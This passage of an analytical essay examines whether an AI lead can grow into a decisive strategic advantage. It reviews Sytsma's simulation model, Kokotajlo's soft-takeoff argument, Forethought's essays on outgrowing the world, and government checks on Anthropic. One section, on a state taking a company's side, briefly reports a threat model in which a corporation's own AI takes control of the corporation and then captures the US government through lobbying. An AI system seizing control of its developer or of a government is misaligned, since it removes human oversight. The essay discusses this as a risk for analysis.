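| λ_x | Whether a technology gap fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
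| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λ is −0.2, a gap with nothing to sustain it halves in about three and a half years. AI produces learning only when it runs, so hardware limits the first equation as well as the second.

The deployment range draws on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the hardware range draws on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. There is no comparable history for learning or ρ, so Sytsma lets them vary from no effect to a dominant one.

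### Two routes without self-improving AI

If λ_x is positive, better AI helps build better AI, and the technology gap grows by itself. But either of two loops can also widen a gap when λ_x is negative.

In the deployment flywheel, better AI gets used more, and wider use makes it better. Suppose hardware is plentiful, and the technology and deployment gaps each fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. A technology gap of *x* adds ρ*x* a year to the deployment gap, which loses 0.2*z*, so deployment settles at *z* = ρ*x*/0.2. Learning from that deployment adds βρ*x*/0.2 a year to the technology gap, which loses 0.2*x*. The gain is larger than the loss if βρ is greater than 0.04. For any pair of fading rates, the condition is

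β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z.

If β and ρ are both 0.3, the gap eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, so a twofold lead in technology becomes fourfold in about seven years. If both are 0.1, the gap shrinks at the same rate. The gap widens when the product of β and ρ is above 0.04, which is true for about five in six pairs drawn at random from the model's range of 0 to 1. The widening usually doesn't last long, because deployment runs into the limits of hardware.

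The second loop, hardware reinvestment, then takes over. Deployment can only be as large as the hardware allows, so *h* replaces *z*. If other capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is *x* + *h*. Income adds μ(*x* + *h*) a year to the hardware gap, which loses 0.2*h*, so it settles at *h* = μ*x*/(0.2 − μ). Learning from that hardware has to outweigh the 0.2*x* that the technology gap loses each year, and the general condition is

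β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ).

With both fading rates at −0.2, the learning required depends heavily on reinvestment:

| Reinvestment (μ) | Hardware gap that a technology gap of 1 supports | Learning (β) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 0.025 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.8 |

In the last two rows, widening the gap would take more learning than the model allows, so the gap closes. When reinvestment is weak, each year's income buys little hardware, and the hardware gap fades before much of it can build up.

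Sytsma matches the range for μ to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income. The lower figure is roughly what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the upper is a wartime effort. The United States is now well inside this range. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in AI data centres will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

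Taken at face value, 2.5 percent would be too little to widen the gap in this example, and 3.6 percent would be enough only if learning were close to its maximum. These figures are only a rough guide because they are shares of GDP, whereas μ measures how much faster the leader's hardware grows than the follower's for a given income gap, and the follower may be investing heavily too.

One of Sytsma's examples shows how limited hardware can hold back the flywheel. All three gaps fade at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The technology gap would grow with unlimited hardware, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but it shrinks with limited hardware, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. It shrinks by only about 2 percent a year and takes some 30 years to halve, so a lead can last for decades without becoming decisive.

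### What 4,000 simulations found

Because nobody knows the true coefficients, Sytsma drew them at random from their ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs cover four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment, and they ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 844 | 21% |
| The gap widens but stays under 100-fold for 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
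| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

If two economies start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years. In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with such a gap, λ_x was positive, so technology reinforced itself. Hardware reinvestment caused the gap in 80 more runs, and the deployment flywheel in only two. According to Sytsma, self-reinforcing technology typically took about ten years to produce a 100-fold gap, though in some runs it took only three, while the other two loops took about 14.5.

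The gaps in the middle group are widening, so they count as decisive in the model, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower. A follower that close would still have plenty of money to respond with. That hardly fits the definition of a decisive advantage, which requires that the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The length of the head start barely affected whether the gap widened or narrowed. About a fifth of runs converged whether the head start lasted three months or two years. In this respect the model behaves like the simple formula in the first section and unlike Arthur's model, in which a lead is secure only above a certain size. With fast capital, however, the longer head start raised the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap from 45.8 percent to 62 percent.

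### Why faster capital changes the size of the gap more than its direction

Sytsma simulates two extreme kinds of capital market. In the fast one, money for buildings and equipment immediately follows productivity, so the capital gap and the income gap both equal *x* + *z*. In the slow one, each bloc builds up capital from its own savings, and the capital gap moves 7 to 12 percent of the way towards the income gap each year.

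Suppose technology and deployment give the leader a combined gap of 1. With fast capital, the leader's income is immediately 2.7 times the follower's. With slow capital, it is twice the follower's at first and about 2.3 times after ten years. After a 12-month head start, 56.6 percent of runs with fast capital reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 45.6 percent with slow capital. The share of runs that converged was almost the same, at 20.6 percent with fast capital and 20 percent with slow.

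When hardware is plentiful, other capital doesn't appear in the equations for technology and deployment, so it can't turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. When hardware is scarce, other capital matters because it raises the income that pays for hardware. But the reinvestment condition is the same in both kinds of market. Slow capital eventually provides the same support for a given lead, and the delay mostly reduces the number of gaps that reach 100-fold within the 20 years.

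Neither kind of market includes investors who fund a leader because they expect it to win. The model can approximate them only by letting the two blocs pay different prices for capital. Suppose a dollar's worth of equipment costs the follower 15 cents a year, including wear, and the leader 10 cents. With fast capital, the leader's income would be about 19 percent higher than technology and deployment alone would make it. This one-time gain doesn't change the conditions under which the gap widens. A feedback loop would require the leader's capital to get cheaper relative to the follower's each time the lead grew, which the model leaves out.

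### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI, which weakens the flywheel. Sytsma simulated these policies only in runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

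At full strength, denial prevented that gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Containment prevented it in 19 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Denial works well against reinvestment because that loop needs several links at once, so weakening a few of them can push the loop below its threshold. When technology reinforces itself, the other links only affect how quickly the gap grows.

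In a summary of the work, Sytsma says that weak policies adopted early consistently did better than strong ones adopted late. The detailed results support this less well for hardware reinvestment. Strong denial was about equally effective at most of the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial. Acting early mattered more when advances in technology led to further advances, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the extreme gaps.

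### How much the assumptions decide

The headline 51 percent depends mostly on the range for λ_x. Because λ_x is drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, technology is self-reinforcing by assumption in about five eighths of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5 percent did, and more than half converged. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent.

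The upper limit of 0.5 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. Half of the improvement then counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after the follower has copied what it can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2, and technology would feed itself in 40 percent of runs. Evidence that AI is already speeding up research doesn't show that λ_x is positive, because that requires the leader to gain more from the speedup than its follower.

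Sytsma replies that the simulations map what could happen under deep uncertainty and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of the method, and it means the 51 percent shouldn't be read as a probability. The report's robustness checks don't remove the difficulty either. For example, reducing capital's share of income to 0.1 changes the proportion of widening gaps by less than one percentage point, but leaves the range for λ_x unchanged.

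The fixed coefficients are another weakness. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so its catch-up may get stronger as the gap grows. Suppose a small gap, measured in natural logs, grows by 10 percent of itself a year, and each unit of gap takes five percentage points off that growth rate. The gap then stops at 2, with the leader about seven times ahead. If each unit takes off only one point, the gap stops at 10, with the leader 22,000 times ahead. Sytsma accepts that stronger catch-up would make divergence less common and turn endless growth into a very large but limited gap, though the first case shows that the limit need not be very large.

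*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of catch-up among AI developers. It argues that returns to investment diminish, so a developer has the most room to improve where it is behind, and competition gives it a reason to improve there. If capability rises with the logarithm of total investment, an extra $10 billion raises capability about seven times as much for a developer that has spent $10 billion as for one that has spent $100 billion. The paper doesn't treat convergence as certain, since a leader can stay ahead if its total investment keeps pulling away.

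Diffusion may also be faster than Sytsma's model allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies a possible agreement between countries to pause AI development. In its model, diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. At that rate a gap would halve in six and a half months, compared with at least 2.3 years in Sytsma's model. If we use Gan's rate in the reinvestment condition and hardware gaps fade at 0.2 a year, even the strongest reinvestment would need a β of almost 1.3, which is outside the range. But the 10.6 percent comes from a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, not from measurements. Gan and Sytsma also measure capability differently.

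The coefficients could also change in the leader's favour. Sytsma suggests that learning might become stronger as AI systems improve and their use produces more valuable data. A follower might also fall so far behind that it could no longer understand or run what it was trying to copy.

The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour, so deployment counts fully towards income. AI in 2026 can't do that, so the results describe a possible later period. In an appendix, Sytsma allows people to remain useful and finds that this weakens every loop that runs through deployment but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. For example, if a given deployment gap added only half as much to income, the learning required in the first row of the reinvestment table would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

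### From blocs to companies

Applying the model to OpenAI or Anthropic changes several of its coefficients in different directions. Technology leads probably fade faster between companies than between blocs, because knowledge leaks easily between rivals. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead halves in six to 12 months, which implies a λ_x between −0.7 and −1.4, far below the model's minimum of −0.3.

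Reinvestment could be much stronger, though. No country is likely to spend most of its income on computing power, but Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its revenue on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. If μ were larger than the rate at which a hardware gap fades, the gap would grow even without learning. This can't happen in Sytsma's simulations, because μ never exceeds 0.1 and hardware gaps always fade at least that fast.

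Outside investors weaken this link because companies can buy hardware with money they raise as well as money they earn. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was far larger than Anthropic's, yet its commitments for computing power were about three quarters as large as Anthropic's. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the companies that own the data centres are also getting a growing share of their money from lenders and other outside investors, and that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, at more than $800 billion. Outside investors strengthen the loop if they back whichever company is ahead, but when they spread their money among rivals, as many did in 2026, a gap in income produces a much smaller gap in hardware.

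A bloc's advantage also doesn't belong to any one company. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But several competing American companies share that total, and a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage would make the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lead in research is also only a few months, so a ninefold hardware gap has not yet produced a comparable gap in technology. Either extra hardware improves technology less than the flywheel requires, or diffusion removes much of the benefit.

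Sytsma's model assumes competitive markets inside each bloc, so it can't show one company pulling away from the others in its bloc. It also leaves out third parties. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why third parties matter. If larger economies grow faster, a country with 25 percent of world output would outgrow smaller countries that were isolated from each other. But if the other 75 percent trade with each other, they act as a single larger economy and outgrow it instead. Forethought considers diffusion the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, and thinks preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort.

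In an appendix to the same work, Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. One way to keep it would be to attract enough investment with its better demonstrations to buy most of the world's computing power, which is the most extreme form of the capital feedback loop. It would then have to turn that monopoly into physical production before a rival caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company that began with $1 trillion would have to double it about nine times to own more than everyone else. Doing so within nine months would require doubling every month. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital stood still. According to a later note, faster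 doubling is more plausible after a period of rapid self-improvement in AI. A company might control diffusion better than a country could, because it can decide what to sell, but Forethought still thinks it unlikely that one would outgrow the world.

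## From the largest company to a decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by Forethought). A company could sell every frontier model in the world and still fall far short of this, because governments could tax it, courts could overrule it, and no army would take its orders. TSMC already had about half of its market in 2020, but an American export rule still forced it to drop one of its two largest customers that year.

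A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, whether or not anyone uses it, and it depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. North Korea could kill millions of people with its nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule South Korea, let alone the world.

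### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

In Bostrom's best-known scenario, one AI project improves so suddenly that nobody has time to respond. Critics reply that progress will be gradual and widely shared, so rivals will stay close behind and can join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts gradual progress but rejects that conclusion. If the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano forecasts, Kokotajlo sees at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

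Kokotajlo's first premise is that a 30-year lead in technology used to be enough to conquer the world. He borrows Elo ratings from chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were also obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He says he is no historian. The premise looks weakest after 1945. A country with the technology of 2026 couldn't have conquered the world of 1996 without risking its own cities, because several countries already had nuclear missiles.

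The second premise adjusts those 30 years for faster progress in the future. If progress is 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead in the past, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months is enough.

Third, Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

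The fourth premise is that a leading project wouldn't have to sell its discoveries. Kokotajlo argues that investors, a parent company or a government could support it for about five years. DeepMind was then losing its parent roughly a billion dollars a year. Outside capital would therefore let the project keep its discoveries secret as well as buy chips. This premise was easier to accept in 2019 than in late 2026, when OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round despite its large revenue.

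Kokotajlo also explains why a leader wouldn't need to discover more than everyone else combined. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 60. The rivals have 600 secrets between them, but each can use only its own, so the leader works with 1,100 ideas and every rival with 1,060. If more ideas lead to faster discoveries, the leader pulls further ahead.

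The rivals could pool their secrets and work with as many as 1,600 ideas. Kokotajlo replies that sharing AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. That may be true, but the followers would then have gained it by combining, rather than the leader by extending a narrow lead.

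One of his figures also seems to be wrong. In his scenario, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he says is worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50. A six-month lead therefore reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. A three-month lead, about what separates the best open-weight models from the public frontier, would reach it only if progress were at least 120 times as fast, which is outside Christiano's range.

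### Two cars on a slip road

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of secret ideas a project has that its rival lacks, and the clock-time lead, which is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each gains 3 metres per second of speed every second until it reaches 30 metres per second, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off. Once both are at full speed, the gap is 90 metres, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If every project kept all its ideas secret, a general speed-up would likewise increase the leader's advantage in ideas but leave its lead in time unchanged.

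In practice, much of what a project uses comes from outside. Kokotajlo considers a leader that discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public sources. It is as if a strong wind, blowing equally on both cars, supplied 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The table shows what might happen if all research became ten times as fast:

| | Before the speed-up | A year after it |
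|---|---|---|
| New public ideas a year | 90 | 900 |
| Leader's own new ideas a year | 10 | 100 |
| Follower's own new ideas a year | 9 | 90 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 100 | 110 |
| Leader's lead in time | 12 months | 1.3 months |

The follower now gains 990 ideas a year, so it needs only 1.3 months to find the 110 it lacks. To stay 12 months ahead, the leader would have had to discover about 980 ideas of its own that year instead of 100.

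Kokotajlo lists several forces that might lengthen a lead. The leading project may find it easier to attract talent and investment, its users may supply useful data, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His argument therefore includes the capital feedback loop, but he concludes that such forces would have to be "very strong indeed" to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. He makes an exception for a company that does much of the world's research itself. He thinks 30 percent of the strategically relevant work at the start of a speed-up lasting several years would probably be enough. Leading developers now publish much less than they did, so the public share of research may well be below 90 percent.

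A reader asked Kokotajlo whether power depends more on the gap in ideas than on the gap in time, and he answered "maybe". If two armies fought tomorrow, the gap in ideas would matter more, because each would fight with what it had that day. But the gap in time limits how long the leader has to turn ideas into weapons. A leader 1.3 months ahead might carry out a devastating cyberattack, but it couldn't build a chip factory or an army of robots unless AI had made construction far faster.

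### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the same discussion, another reader suggests that controlling more than half the world's output would probably be enough to win by plain military force. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay from the previous section examines how a country might reach that position without attacking anyone.

In recent history, the world's output has grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks this could change after AGI, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then get faster as an economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

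*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If *k* is 0.02, an economy of size 2 starts by growing at 4 percent a year and one of size 1 at 2 percent:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

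The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Since countries that trade grow together as one economy, a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 percent to 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

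No country makes everything it needs, though. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it might accept the loss, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. A company is in a much weaker position, because it depends on others for electricity, buildings and legal protection as well as chips.

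Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, partly because robots designed by AI still have to be built, and most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. He expects American AI to instruct German workers in German factories, which would then build the next generation of robots. If several American developers competed for this business, German companies might keep most of the gains, whereas a monopolist could charge much more. Competition between AI companies therefore makes it harder for their country to outgrow the others.

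Members of the winning group also have reason to distrust each other. If 100 people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and a government could stop its own country from splitting.

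### Where Anthropic stands on this scale

Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $68 billion, less than 0.1 percent of world output (roughly $100 trillion). It would have to grow about 735-fold to equal half of world output. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. If Anthropic captured all of that market, its revenue would still be less than a third of today's world output.

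Even 0.1 percent overstates Anthropic's share of world output. World output counts only the value that each business adds, and much of Anthropic's revenue goes to cloud providers and chipmakers.

Revenue is also a poor measure of power. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, around 1 percent of one year's American output, and gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years. By most estimates, North Korea's economy is less than half the size of Anthropic's revenue, but its weapons deter far richer countries. Sales would likewise greatly understate the importance of an AI model that could disable other countries' defences.

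Dario Amodei makes a similar claim about countries in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. About five centuries separate those armies, so the comparison assumes progress well over 100 times as fast as in the past. It also assumes a lead of years, but the American lead over China is a matter of months.

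Very fast growth would make a company's starting size much less important. Growing 735-fold takes about nine and a half doublings, close to the number the $1 trillion company in the previous section needed. A company that began ten times as rich would need only about 3.3 fewer doublings. Raising an extra $100 billion would therefore matter less than how quickly the company could turn AI into factories and robots, and how long it kept its lead. But customers can't pay a company more than they earn, so it could grow this much only if the whole economy expanded enormously or the company took over much of the world's production itself.

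### What governments and rivals can do

Economic size doesn't remove military obstacles either. The American economy is more than ten times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't impose its will on Russia, because Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A company or country would have to neutralise such weapons to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A larger budget alone wouldn't achieve this, though technology far ahead of everyone else's might eventually do so.

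Governments can also act against a company directly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the law allowed the defence secretary to blacklist the company immediately on urgent national security grounds (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

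Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The outcome is therefore uncertain, but the dispute shows that one of the world's most valuable companies couldn't make its largest potential customer accept its terms. It also shows that exclusion has limits, since the ruling was still in force in November and didn't stop Anthropic's public offering.

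A government can go further and split a company up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. That lawsuit took four and a half years, and the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984 came nine years after the government sued. Such lawsuits would be far too slow against a company that doubled in size every month. To act faster, a government would have to seize the company's data centres or cut off their electricity, which it could do quickly only if it recognised the danger in time.

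In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for some of these checks in advance. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow progress at the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also get the power to block training or releases.

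A 75-day wait is about as long as some of the leads it would affect. The leader would stay just as far ahead in time if every developer had to wait, but a follower that didn't have to wait could gain up to 75 days with every new model. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic has already begun to slow down on its own, adopting a 14-day wait and delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead unless rivals slowed down too. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

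The same rules could protect a leader. If compliance cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 10 percent for a developer with $1 billion in revenue. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and Karpf objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide its pace. Other parts of the plan suit Anthropic less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

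So far these are only proposals, and a government's power to restrain a company is a weak check if the government chooses not to use it. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

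Rivals may find it easier to cooperate than Kokotajlo expected, at least in public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September. But endorsing a slower pace is a much smaller concession than sharing research or computing power, which none of them has offered to do.

### When a state takes the company's side

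All these checks depend on the state and the company being on different sides. In his review, Kokotajlo says he imagines a corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism that use advanced AI, rather than by fighting a war against it. He usually imagines this happening after the corporation's own AI has taken control of the corporation. Davidson similarly suggests that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI might fight antitrust cases in court while making the government too dependent on its services to act.

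Amodei cites the East India Company as an example of a business that captured the state or took on some of its functions. The company ruled much of India and had about 200,000 soldiers at the start of the nineteenth century. But it held its trading monopoly by permission of the British state, and Parliament gradually restricted its powers. After a major rebellion in India, the British government took over the company's territories and army in 1858.

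American AI companies don't seem close to controlling Washington. Anthropic lost in the appeals court, and developers' public requests for binding limits have produced no federal law. This evidence is weaker if some companies privately prefer the voluntary accord, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as letting them press ahead and police themselves. We can also infer little from it about what a company could do with AI much more persuasive than the systems of 2026.

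A government could instead adopt a company's lead as its own. In Kokotajlo's scenario, governments nationalise some leading developers, which receive practically unlimited funds. The state would bring an army, territory and power over suppliers, and would no longer have a reason to hold the company back. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. This would add the resources of many countries, but he wants each government to keep its own authority.

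But the state or coalition would then hold the advantage, and the company's small lead over its domestic rivals might hardly matter. The American advantage over China in computing power is much larger for the country as a whole than for any one developer, so a government that combined its country's developers would gain more from pooling their chips than from picking the one a few months ahead.
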